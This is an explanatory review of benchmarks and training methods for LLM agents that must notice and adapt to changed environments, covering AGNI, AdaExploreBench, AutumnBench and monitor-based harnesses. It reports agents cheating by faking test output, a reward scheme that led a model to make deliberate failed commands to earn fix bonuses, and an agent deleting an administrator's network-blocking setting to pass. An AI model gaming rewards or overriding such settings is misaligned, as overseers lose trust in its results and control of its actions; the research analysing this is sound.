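Singh and colleagues' program, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), starts with a solution that worked, looks for an assumption the solution depended on, and changes the environment to make that assumption false. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does every step, from solving the tasks to designing the changes. In one task, an agent has to count the ERROR, WARNING and INFO lines in a folder of log files.

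1. **Find the assumptions.** GPT-5.5 attempts the task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails. The model then reads the attempts, along with a reference solution, and lists the assumptions behind the successful ones. Searching the logs for the word ERROR, for example, works only if the files use an ordinary text encoding.
2. **Break one assumption.** The model proposes up to five changes under each heading that applies (perception, control, constraints or dynamics), and AGNI removes near-duplicates and impractical ideas. In the log task, the change was to save the same text in UTF-16, an encoding that puts a zero byte between the letters. A plain search then finds nothing.
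3. **Check both solutions.** AGNI runs the reference solution in the changed environment and discards the change if the solution still passes. The model also writes a new solution, which has to pass.
4. **Check that an agent can cope.** GPT-5.5 makes eight fresh attempts with the original instruction, and at least one must succeed. Every successful attempt must show that the agent adapted to the change. If any attempt cheats, for example by faking the output that the success test looks for, AGNI discards the change.

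Two runs of the log task show how a silent condition can mislead an agent. The search command worked normally and returned zero for all three words. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the result as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and found the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In the other, GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported that the words weren't there.

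Other changes produce an immediate error. In one task, the command that agents normally use to start a server in the background returns "Operation not permitted". A third kind of change produces no error until the agent runs the right check. In a task to build a login service, the service built without errors but couldn't start because a setting pointed it to a missing file. One GPT-5.5 run launched the service, read the error and fixed the problem. Another stopped after confirming that the finished file existed.

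The final test sets contain 140 pairs of tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2.

### Three measures of adaptation

Let P_base and P_changed be an agent's success rates in the base and changed environments. P_disclosed is its success rate in the changed environment when the instruction also describes the change, but not how to deal with it. Singh and colleagues define

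adaptation gap = P_base − P_changed,

disclosure gain = P_disclosed − P_changed,

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of the base tasks, 60% of the changed tasks, and 81% of the changed tasks when it is told what is different. Its adaptation gap is 30 percentage points and its disclosure gain is 21, so disclosure recovers 21/30, or 70%, of the loss. The other 9 points are still lost after disclosure.

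Telling the agent about the change removes the need to detect and diagnose it, so we can't use the recovery fraction to work out which of the two the agent was bad at. Disclosure also lets the agent plan for the change from the start instead of undoing a failed first attempt. The fraction is unreliable when the gap is small. If the gap is 2 points, a 1-point error in P_disclosed changes the fraction by 50 percentage points.

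The adaptation gap can also be misleading because an agent with a low success rate has fewer points to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, the gaps for Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-2.6 were similar, at 14.3 and 12.4 points. But Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell by about two thirds, from 21.1% to 6.9%, while Kimi-2.6's fell by about a sixth, from 73.8% to 61.4%.

### Results on AGNI's tasks

Singh and colleagues tested seven models, with five attempts per task. The table shows the average success rates (the gaps come from unrounded figures).

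| Task set | Base | Changed | Adaptation gap | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 points | 37% |
| TB-Lite | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 points | 41% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 points | 29% |

Some models ranked differently once the environment changed. In the base environments of Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 94.5% of the time, ahead of Kimi-2.6 (92.7%) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (89.4%). In the changed environments it succeeded 61.9% of the time, behind Kimi-2.6 (74.7%) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (74.2%). GPT-OSS-120B did better than Grok-4.20 in the base environments (78.6% to 71.9%) but worse in the changed ones (29.4% to 35.5%). The same three models came last both times, so an ordinary benchmark score is still a rough guide to how a model will do in a changed environment.

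On Endless Terminals, telling the agents what had changed recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. The agents therefore lost most of this performance because they didn't know what had changed, rather than because they lacked the ability to adapt.

To find out where the other runs went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label each step. An agent counts as having recognized the change if it treated some evidence of the change as unexpected. It counts as having diagnosed the change if it identified the cause well enough to respond, and as having revised its plan if a different method got past the obstacle.

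| Model | Recognized | Diagnosed | Revised | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change about equally often. GPT-5.5 nearly always then diagnosed it and revised its plan, so most of its failures probably come from the fifth of runs in which it did not notice the change. Grok-4.20 failed in far more runs after noticing the change. It repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

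This may have more to do with reasoning than with the models themselves, because Grok-4.20 ran with its reasoning switched off and GPT-5.5 ran at high effort. Raising GPT-5.4-mini from low to high effort increased its success in the changed environments from 41.5% to 61.9%. But more reasoning doesn't always help, since Kimi-2.6 did worse at high effort (70.8%) than at medium (74.7%).

Agents also succeeded more often when they diagnosed the condition before revising their plans. Grok-4.20 succeeded 64% of the time when it revised its plan after a diagnosis and 20% when it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. Part of the difference may be because conditions that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

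The labels should be treated with some caution because the judge was the same model as one of the agents, and it saw the description of the change and the final result of each run. It was told not to infer the earlier stages from the result, but knowing the result could still have influenced its labels. The "revised" label also requires that the new method worked, so it will necessarily correlate closely with success.

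### Hidden rules that change without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests a case in which no command fails. The agent has to learn a hidden rule, apply it, and notice when the rule changes.

In one episode, the agent supervises a production line. For each work order, it sees eight numbers and picks one of four responses, ranging from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another line. Only three of the numbers matter at a time. At first, an order needs a stronger response if it has a lot of labour left, if the line's output is falling, or if a stopped machine will take long to recover. Later, a forecast of machine downtime replaces the recovery time, and rising rather than falling output calls for a stronger response.

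The 256 episodes cover finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. Each has 12 batches of eight cases, and the rule changes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 cases as probes and see how well each of the four responses would work. There is no penalty for probing, but the agent has to decide whether to do it and which cases to try. After each batch, it learns how well its choices worked. Its record then keeps only the scores, without the cases or choices.

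When the rule may have changed, the most useful test is one the agent has already run. A test always gives the same result under the same rule, so a different result proves that the rule has changed. An identical result is weaker evidence that the rule is the same, because a change can leave some cases unaffected.

Wang and colleagues measure performance with *calibrated accuracy*, which gives partial credit for good but not ideal choices and sets random guessing to zero:

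calibrated accuracy = (credit earned − credit from guessing) / (1 − credit from guessing).

For one work order, the four responses were worth 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. On a scale where the worst response gets 0 and the best gets 1, these become 0.57, 1, 0.02 and 0, with an average of 0.40. An agent that always scored 0.57 on orders like this one would have a calibrated accuracy of (0.57 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 28%.

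The researchers also asked each agent, just before the change and again at the end, which fields mattered and in which direction. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Earlier probes repeated after the change | Same assessment before and after | Whole change identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 10.3 | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62% | 7.0 | 21.9% | 17.6% |
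| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53% | 16.0 | 29.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 0.7 | 65.6% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 0.2 | 33.3% | 0% |

Across all eight models, agents gave identical assessments before and after the change in 36.3% of the 2,037 episodes that had both assessments. They did so even though the prompt told them that the rule might change and suggested more probing if their scores dropped.

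An agent can change its assessment without detecting what changed in the environment. Llama-3.1-8B changed its assessment in two thirds of episodes, yet in 91% it identified neither the new field nor the reversed direction. It was probably guessing differently the second time.

Agents found it easier to learn that a new field mattered than to revise what they believed about an old one. They identified the replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and identified the reversal but missed the replacement in only 4.1%. On the production line, GPT-6 Sol worked out that the downtime forecast had become relevant but still believed that falling output called for a stronger response. It had tried two made-up orders that differed only in the trend of output, and authorizing overtime was worth −0.08 when output was falling and 0.12 when it was rising, which was evidence against its belief.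 It still went on to move an order with sharply falling output to another line, the worst of the four responses.

In the first batch after the change, the six models that had been doing clearly better than chance lost 26.9 points of calibrated accuracy on average. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

Wang and colleagues then varied the conditions for seven of the models. Removing the rule change raised calibrated accuracy by 5.3 points on average. Keeping the change but letting agents see their earlier cases and choices raised it by 10.3 points. Forcing agents to probe before every batch increased the average number of different probes from about 43 to 63 per episode, but didn't significantly change their accuracy. The agents therefore seem to have needed better probes, or better use of the results, more than they needed more probes.

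### Errors are easier to notice than lower scores

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized about 80% of AGNI's changes, whereas many agents in AdaExploreBench behaved as if nothing had changed. The results are compatible because the agents had very different evidence.

AGNI's instructions to GPT-5.5 require every change to appear in text the agent reads while working, such as a file listing, an error message or a program's output. Starting a server in the base environment almost never produces "Operation not permitted", so one such message is nearly conclusive evidence that the environment is different.

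An agent in AdaExploreBench that doesn't repeat its probes sees only lower scores, and these have other explanations. Suppose its rule picks the best response 70% of the time before the change and 40% of the time afterwards. If it gets three of eight cases right, the likelihood ratio is

(0.4³ × 0.6⁵) / (0.7³ × 0.3⁵) ≈ 6.

One bad batch is therefore about as informative as one failed turn of the key in the locked chest. An agent that thinks changes are rare should wait for more evidence or repeat an old probe.

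The agents also knew less about the original conditions. A model has learned from a lot of text how log files and servers normally behave, but in AdaExploreBench it has only a few batches to learn the rule. Before the change, agents listed exactly the right three fields in only 23.8% of assessments. An agent whose rule was already wrong can't easily tell a change in the environment from its own mistake.

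The two benchmarks also measure different things. In AGNI, an agent gets credit for recognition as soon as it treats something as unexpected. In AdaExploreBench, an agent could notice that its scores had dropped, fail to work out why, and give the same assessment as before. Researchers could test the explanation directly by running the same agents on loud and silent versions of the same change.

### Finding the moment of change

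In a third test, the agent has to report when a change happens. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds, each with its own rules for how coloured objects move and interact. The agent first explores a world for as long as it chooses, with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. For the change-detection task, it then enters a version of the same world in which one rule will change at some point. It has to announce that it has found the change and pick the first frame that shows it.

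The researchers define the moment of change, t*, as the first step at which the agent's observations would have been impossible under the old rules. This matters in the 17 worlds that include randomness, because an unlikely event doesn't count as a change. If the agent picks frame t and r = t/t*, it scores 1 when t is t* or one step earlier, 0 when t is earlier than that, and

1.377 / (1 − r·e^(−r)) − 1.178

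when t is later. If the change happens at step 20, for example, picking frame 15 scores 0, frame 40 scores 0.71 and frame 60 scores 0.44. The rule is much harsher on false alarms than on delay.

In many worlds, the change appears only if the agent does something to trigger it, so a passive agent might never see it. An agent that acted at random triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average, but never did so in two of the worlds.

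People beat all five tested models at change detection, prediction and planning, the benchmark's three types of task. The comparison somewhat favours people because Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score from 20 human attempts at each problem but gave each model one attempt. The models, which included Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, date from 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how current models would compare.

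How people explored may be of more lasting interest. Resets made up about 12.5% of the different actions they used, whereas resets and waiting together made up less than 7% for every model. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to check a result, and models did this less. In the prediction tasks, models sometimes acknowledged that an observation contradicted a learned rule and then used the rule anyway.

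### A game in which several things change at once

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines hidden rules with several kinds of change. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only a 5-by-5 window of the grid, with occasional errors. Some tiles follow a hidden rule that makes activating them worthwhile or dangerous depending on the agent's energy and nearby hazards. If the agent has plenty of energy when it activates one, the tile turns into a key half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes another hazard.

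The environment also changes every 25 steps, which can make moves less reliable or use more energy. Every 50 steps, the agent may be moved to another place on the grid. After 100 steps, the agent's own movements become less reliable or its sensing uses more energy. The table shows how often each model won, with 50 games per grid size.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
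| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasize that the ranking of models depends on grid size. However, each win rate comes from 50 games and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so many of the changes in ranking could be due to chance. They also tested one difficulty at a time and found that some models did better with more noise or more frequent relocation. Each of those results comes from five games, so a single win changes the rate by 20 points.

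The wins also may not reflect adaptation, because an agent can do well in this game by finishing before anything changes. GPT-5 mini's winning games on the smallest grid lasted 23 steps on average, so many of them must have ended before the first change at step 25. On grids where a model won regularly, its winning games averaged at most 85 steps, so few of them can have reached the change at step 100. A matched set of games without the changes would have made it possible to calculate an adaptation gap.

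### From a test score to a failure rate

AGNI has matched pairs, and its adaptation gap measures how much performance drops on changes already known to make an existing solution fail. AGNI keeps only changes that make the original solution fail, and its instructions are to make changes that will lower the success of a less careful agent. The gap therefore doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

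To estimate a real failure rate, we would also need to know how often such changes happen. Suppose that 2% of an agent's jobs involve one, and that the agent has the average success rates on Endless Terminals. Its overall success rate would be

0.98 × 84.1% + 0.02 × 53.4% = 83.5%,

only 0.6 points lower than without any changes. If half its jobs involved one, the loss would be about 15 points. Nobody has measured this share for real deployments, and it surely varies. An agent that works in one company's stable system will meet fewer changes than one that starts each job on an unfamiliar machine.

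Singh and colleagues checked how realistic their changes are by having GPT-5.5 rate, from 1 to 5, how plausibly each could occur in practice. Of the 345 changes, 72% scored at least 4, but only 27 (8%) got the top score, for closely matching a documented or widely known kind of failure. GPT-5.5 also designed the changes it rated, and a change it rated as plausible can still be rare.

Using only GPT-5.5 to construct the tasks also affects the comparison between models. GPT-5.5 solved every changed task at least once during construction, which favours it because no other model had that guarantee. On the other hand, AGNI designed the changes to break GPT-5.5's assumptions. The changes matter to the other models too. At least 90.7% of each model's runs touched the part of the environment that had changed, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

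The success test can also reward the wrong kind of adaptation. In one task, an agent has to repair the program that installs Python packages, and the changed environment includes a setting that stops the program from looking up packages online. GPT-OSS-120B found the setting, deleted it and passed. But as with the read-only folder, an administrator might have added the setting on purpose. Every task in AGNI can be finished, so an agent that stops to ask whether it may remove the setting fails.

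### Why a test also needs harmless changes

A good test should be hard to pass by reacting to everything. In most of these benchmarks, a needless reaction costs the agent little.

| Test | What the agent knows in advance | Evidence of the change | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNI | Nothing about a change | Errors, odd output or a failed check | Lower base success, if the reaction causes a failure |
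| AdaExploreBench | The rule may change | Lower scores or different probe results | Worse choices, if the agent drops a correct rule |
| AutumnBench | One rule will change | An event that the old rules don't allow | A score of zero for reporting too early |
| Grid game | The world may change | Failed moves, relocation or a message in the log | Wasted steps and energy |

AutumnBench is the only one of these benchmarks that directly penalizes false alarms. But all its change-detection tasks contain a change, so an agent never has to conclude that nothing has changed. AdaExploreBench includes episodes without a rule change, but agents give only one assessment in those, at the end. So we can't count how often they would have reported a change that didn't occur.

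Suppose we compare a careful agent and a jumpy agent on 1,000 jobs, 20 of which involve a harmful change. The careful agent raises an alarm in 80% of the harmful cases and 5% of the others. The jumpy agent raises an alarm in 95% of the harmful cases and 60% of the others.

| | Careful agent | Jumpy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes caught | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| False alarms | 49 | 588 |
| Share of alarms that are justified | 25% | 3% |

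A test with only harmful changes would rank the jumpy agent first, but that agent would interrupt more than half of all jobs to catch three more harmful changes, and people would probably start to ignore its alarms. The extra alarms could still be worthwhile if a missed change destroys a company's records and an alarm only delays a job by a few seconds, but we need both error rates to decide. Fu and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they warned agents about faulty guidance. The warning hurt performance when the guidance was accurate.

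To measure false alarms, a test should include harmless changes as well as unchanged environments. These changes should be as noticeable as the harmful ones but leave the right action the same. An agent that reacts to any difference would raise no false alarms in an exact copy of the environment it knows, but it would raise them constantly in real systems, which differ from one another in many unimportant ways.

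In the database example, testers could create two versions of the environment, both on servers with unfamiliar names. The first would contain the test copy and the second a live database. Deleting the old rows would still be right in the first version but disastrous in the second. An agent that ignores server names would delete the rows in both versions, and one that distrusts every unfamiliar name would refuse in both. To get both right, an agent would have to find out what kind of database it is using, for example by checking for recent writes.

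When a change doesn't affect the task, such as a new server name, testers should record how often the agent abandons a plan that still works and how often it stops for no reason. They should also compare its success rate with the one in the base environment. These measures are more useful than a count of how often the agent flags the change, because an agent that notices the new name, checks it and carries on has done nothing wrong.

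AGNI could supply many of these controls with little extra work. It currently discards a changed environment if the original solution still passes there, but that environment may contain the kind of harmless change the test lacks.

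## Training agents to notice and adapt

Singh and colleagues used the program that builds AGNI's test pairs to make 4,000 changed environments for training, based on tasks that don't appear in the tests. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on these environments.

### How the training works

They mostly used *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the others in its group. In the simplest version, the *advantage* of attempt i is

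A_i = R_i − (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N,

where R_i is the attempt's reward and N is the number of attempts. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to count the errors in log files that use an unusual encoding. Four attempts succeed because the model inspected the raw bytes. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, so it is 0.75 for the successful attempts and −0.25 for the others. Training then makes the model more likely to inspect the bytes, although nobody told it that the encoding was the problem. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

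### Practice in changed environments

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three sets of 8,000 tasks. One contained only original tasks. The unpaired set contained 4,000 original tasks and changed versions of 4,000 other tasks. The paired set contained the original and changed versions of the same 4,000 tasks. The table shows success rates on the 140 test pairs from Endless Terminals.

| Training | Base | Changed | Adaptation gap | Share of successes lost |
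|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 points | 80% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 points | 80% |
| Unpaired set | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 points | 51% |
| Paired set | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 points | 51% |

Ordinary training widened the adaptation gap by more than 16 points because the model became better at the tasks while depending on familiar conditions as much as before. It lost about 80% of its successes in changed environments both before and after training.

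Adding changed environments to training more than doubled success in the changed tests and did not clearly reduce it in the base tests. Training on the paired set worked slightly better than training on the unpaired set, even though the paired set contained half as many different tasks. Singh and colleagues suggest that seeing both versions of a task may help a model learn when a change requires a different strategy. But the 1.9-point difference could easily be due to chance, and GRPO only compares attempts made in the same environment, so it never compares the two versions.

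Training on the paired set also helped the larger Qwen3-14B, whose success rate in changed environments was 35.5%, compared with 24.6% after ordinary training. The gains were much smaller on the harder TB-Lite tasks, which come from a different source. Qwen3-8B went from 2.7% to 5.0% on those tasks.

A method called ECHO did nearly as well without training on any changed environments. It adds to GRPO by also training the model to predict what the terminal will print. With ECHO, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 68.7% of base environments and 26.3% of changed ones. A model that knows what a command normally prints may notice an abnormal result more easily. But ECHO also greatly improved performance in base environments, so some of the gain in changed ones may come from greater general skill.

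None of these success rates proves that training improved detection. The trained models may have learned a method that works in both environments. For example, an agent that always checks a file's encoding before searching it will pass both versions of the log task without noticing that anything has changed. Researchers could test for this by telling the trained models what has changed. If training improved detection, this information should help them less than it helped the untrained model.

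### Naming the purpose of each action

In AGNI's tests, the agents that adapted well were better at diagnosing surprising results. Singh and colleagues therefore had the model label each command with its purpose: EXECUTE, INSPECT, DIAGNOSE, REVISE or VERIFY. They also tried small rewards for using the labels in ways that looked sensible. All the models below trained on the paired set.

| Version | Base | Changed |
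|---|---|---|
| No labels | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| Labels in testing only | 61.3% | 32.6% |
| Labels in training and testing | 64.3% | 37.9% |
| Labels, plus rewards for recovering and checking | 69.6% | 38.0% |
| Labels, plus rewards for new fixes | 53.9% | 25.1% |
| Labels, plus rewards for new fixes, checking and finishing | 67.0% | 38.8% |

Labels helped most when the model used them throughout training. Some of the gain may come from the accompanying instructions, which advise the model to diagnose or revise when it sees unexpected behaviour. The experiment did not test these instructions without the labels.

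Extra rewards for recovering and checking changed the model's behaviour far more than its results. The share of runs in which the model checked its work after its last change rose from 49.4% to 87.3%. But the model formally declared the task finished, which earned no reward, in only 0.3% of runs.

The harmful version rewarded new fixes that followed a failed command. In a run that passed the final test, the model earned 0.1 for each of up to two such fixes and lost 0.05 if any command had failed. A model that made one mistake and then tried two fixes could therefore earn

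1 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 1.15,

compared with 1 for a run without mistakes. Singh and colleagues paid only a quarter of the bonus in runs that failed the final test, which removed the incentive there but not in successful runs. Under this scheme, the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%. The model also followed 88.2% of failures with a DIAGNOSE or REVISE label within two commands, up from 31.5%, while its success rate in changed environments fell by more than 12 points. The reward depended on labels and commands rather than on whether the diagnosis was correct, so the model could earn it without diagnosing anything.

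### Training on altered tool descriptions

Zhou and colleagues applied domain randomization, a robotics method of training in many varied simulators, to tool calls. Their method, ToolRL-DR, alters the roughly 4,000 training examples of ToolRL, an existing GRPO recipe. The method uses every kind of alteration in AgentRobustBench except runtime errors, because the examples are fixed text and a runtime error can only occur when a tool responds.

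The trained model still got better at handling runtime errors. The table compares models with 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy with runtime errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Supervised training on unaltered examples | 59.8% | 2.1% | 57.7 points |
| ToolRL on unaltered examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| ToolRL-DR on altered examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |

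ToolRL-DR closed about 27% of the gap compared with ordinary ToolRL, but the gap was already 23.7 points before either kind of training. Ordinary ToolRL made the model worse at recovering from errors, and altering the examples seems mainly to have prevented this. The result for misleading tool names is stronger evidence of learning, because the gap fell from 44.6 points in the starting model to 33.1 with ToolRL-DR, although the model had practised on that kind of alteration.

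Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce example calls, almost eliminated recovery. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) also found that supervised and reinforcement-trained agents both get worse in open environments, but for different reasons. The supervised agents tended to overfit to the sequences of steps in their training examples.

### Is retrying a form of detection?

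Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more persistent retrying, and their counts mostly support this. In the 1,194 tests with a runtime error, the ordinary ToolRL model failed 380 times because it made no further call, while ToolRL-DR failed this way about 240 times. Wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, and correct calls rose from 386 to 492. At the ordinary model's accuracy, the extra calls would have added about 66 correct ones, so the other 40 or so came from greater accuracy.

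A retry doesn't show that the model detected a fault. A program that repeated its first call regardless of the reply would get full marks on every test in which that call was correct, even if it was resending expired credentials.

A better test would include errors that a retry can't fix, such as a missing permission, and successful replies after which a retry would do harm, such as a completed payment that would then be made twice. This would help distinguish a model that had learned to detect faults from one that had learned only to persist, which would do well on timeouts but also retry in these cases.

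### Reinforcement learning with the key and the chest

In the key-and-chest game, we can calculate the right choice after each failure, so we can tell persistence from good judgement. The table shows how reinforcement learning changed the choices that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' small models made when they had only one attempt left.

| Situation | Better tool | Chose hammer before training | Chose hammer after training |
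|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of locks broken, one failure | Key | 22% | 10% |
| 5% of locks broken, two failures | Hammer | 56% | 77% |
| 30% of locks broken, one failure | Hammer | 67% | 84% |

After reinforcement learning, the models switched less often when switching was premature and more often when it was justified. The key opens most chests, so training could have made them less likely to switch in both cases. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible player.

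This worked only if the model already switched and won often enough for training to reinforce switching. The researchers made switching rarer in the games the models first learned from. When the hammer appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in 1 of every 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs learned to switch with the usual amount of training. Training in those runs kept rewarding the key, which cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

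The game has nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, and agents also tended to learn to switch tools for all of the rules or none. Of 210 runs, 138 ended with the agent having learned to switch for none of the rules, 53 for all nine and 19 for only some. In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of using that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned something general, such as trying the other tool when the usual one keeps failing.

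### Counting the groups that contain a success

Before training starts, we can estimate whether a run will learn to switch. Let q_i be the probability that one attempt at problem i switches at the right time and wins, N the number of attempts in a group, and r the number of times the run uses each problem. The expected number of successful groups is

D = Σ over i of r · [1 − (1 − q_i)^N].

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted the results of 400 runs with the formula

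P(run learns to switch) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 · log₁₀ D)).

An agent has about a 10% chance of learning to switch with 10 successful groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and about a 90% chance with 80.

Suppose a run has 102,400 attempts, 5% of the problems have a broken lock, and each attempt at one of those problems has a 1% chance of a winning switch. We can expect about 51 winning switches however we divide the attempts into groups. With groups of 4, there are 25,600 groups, of which 1,280 have a broken lock. Each of these 1,280 groups has a 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9% chance of containing a winning switch, so about 50 of them do.

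| Attempts per group | Groups with a broken lock | Chance of at least one winning switch | Successful groups | Chance of learning to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 3.9% | 50 | 69% |
| 64 | 80 | 47% | 38 | 53% |
| 256 | 20 | 92% | 18 | 23% |

Large groups waste successes, because one successful switch to the hammer is enough to steer training towards it, and a second in the same group adds little. Only 1 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 256, compared with 9 of 10 with groups of 4 or 16. When the same 400 problems were used eight times each, all 10 runs with groups of 256 learned to switch. Continuing one long run also worked better than dividing its training into several fresh starts.

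The threshold of 35 successful groups won't apply to other models. Even within the game, a lower learning rate required two to three times as many. The largest model had only 85 million parameters, and OLMo-3-7B couldn't play whole games reliably enough to be trained this way.

The principle helps explain why AGNI's training could work. Qwen3-8B already succeeded in 7.1% of its attempts in changed environments. If every task were equally hard, 69% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. The real share is lower because some tasks are much harder than others, but there were probably still many successful attempts to reinforce.

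*SENTINEL* (2026) uses an agent's failed runs to identify its weaknesses and generate practice tasks for them. Such tasks can give the agent more chances to learn than a fixed collection does, but with GRPO it learns only from tasks it solves on some attempts but not others.

### Changing the agent's structure instead of its weights

Developers can also change the program around a model without changing the model itself. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that psychologists use with children. A machine lights up when the right objects are on it, and the agent has to work out the rule by adding and removing five objects, A to E.

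At first the machine needs both A and B to light up. After it has lit up three times, the rule changes without notice, and the machine needs C, D and E together. The agent has 75 moves, and its answer must match the rule in force when the agent stops.

All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The plain agent got only a description of the task. A second agent also got a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses and verify the answer. The researchers then added monitors to this second agent. One monitor uses a smaller model to rate, from 0 to 10, whether a rule that used to work has stopped working. If the rating is 6 or more, the program tells the agent that the rule appears to have changed and adds a stage to investigate the change.

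| Result, out of 50 runs each | Plain agent | With plan | With plan and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 35 | 34 | 45 |
| Triggered the change but never lit the machine again | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Lit the machine under the new rule | 30 | 33 | 43 |
| Correct among those | 22 (73%) | 31 (94%) | 41 (95%) |

The plan helped agents identify the new rule after they found a combination that worked. But it also led more of them to trigger the change and then answer with the old rule, so overall accuracy didn't improve. The monitors fixed most of that problem.

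Alderete and colleagues say the agents that never lit the machine again saw no evidence of the change. But they count only the times the machine lit up as evidence, so this group also includes agents that saw A and B fail and answered "A and B" anyway. A warning could help those agents.

The paper reports 100% sensitivity for the rule-change monitor, but this figure covers only runs that the agent went on to solve. Over five batches of tests, the monitor raised an alarm in 136 of the 157 runs in which the rule changed (87%). An alarm is not always necessary, since the plain agent had no monitor and still found the new rule in 22 runs.

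The monitors didn't help with random noise in another version of the test, where the correct objects lit the machine only 70% of the time. A monitor for randomness raised an alarm in 77% of runs, but accuracy was 73% with monitors and 77% without them. Agents that received the alarm had a correct diagnosis but no good way to act on it.

The researchers wrote a monitor for each kind of change they tested, so a warning nearly revealed what had changed. The monitors would help less with kinds of change the researchers had not foreseen. ToolEVO, a method from 2025, depends less on such specific warnings. It uses tree search to help agents adapt when tools' names and behaviour change without notice, according to *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026). The search explores several possible calls, which is safe only if the agent can undo them or try them in a copy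 of the environment.

### What each method teaches

These methods differ in what has to recognise the change. With monitors, the program around the model does most of the detecting, and developers can check when it raised an alarm. With AGNI's training, the model has to work out for itself how to get past each change. Nobody has to describe the change to it, but it is harder to tell what the model has learned. Singh and colleagues describe methods between these two, in which a teacher model demonstrates recoveries or an outside source supplies the diagnosis. Those can teach an agent a repair it would never have found by itself, which GRPO can't do if every attempt fails.

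A model trained only on success can also learn the wrong behaviour when a condition is hidden. If the final test checks only that the old rows are gone, more training makes the model more likely to delete rows in live databases too.

### When agents expect too many changes

The share of changed environments in training affects how readily an agent suspects a change. Half of the environments in AGNI's paired and unpaired sets are changed, which is probably a far higher share than most agents will encounter in deployment.

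Suppose a model learns the key-and-chest game with half the locks broken. After one failure, the lock has an 83% chance of being broken, so the model learns to use the hammer on its last attempt. If only 5% of locks are broken in a new environment, that chance after one failure is 21%. Using the hammer there wins 21% of the time, while using the key would win 63%.

This matters less when the evidence is strong, such as an informative error message. Qwen3-8B's success rate in base environments also didn't fall after it was trained with changed environments. But those tests contained no harmless changes, so they can't show whether false alarms became more common.

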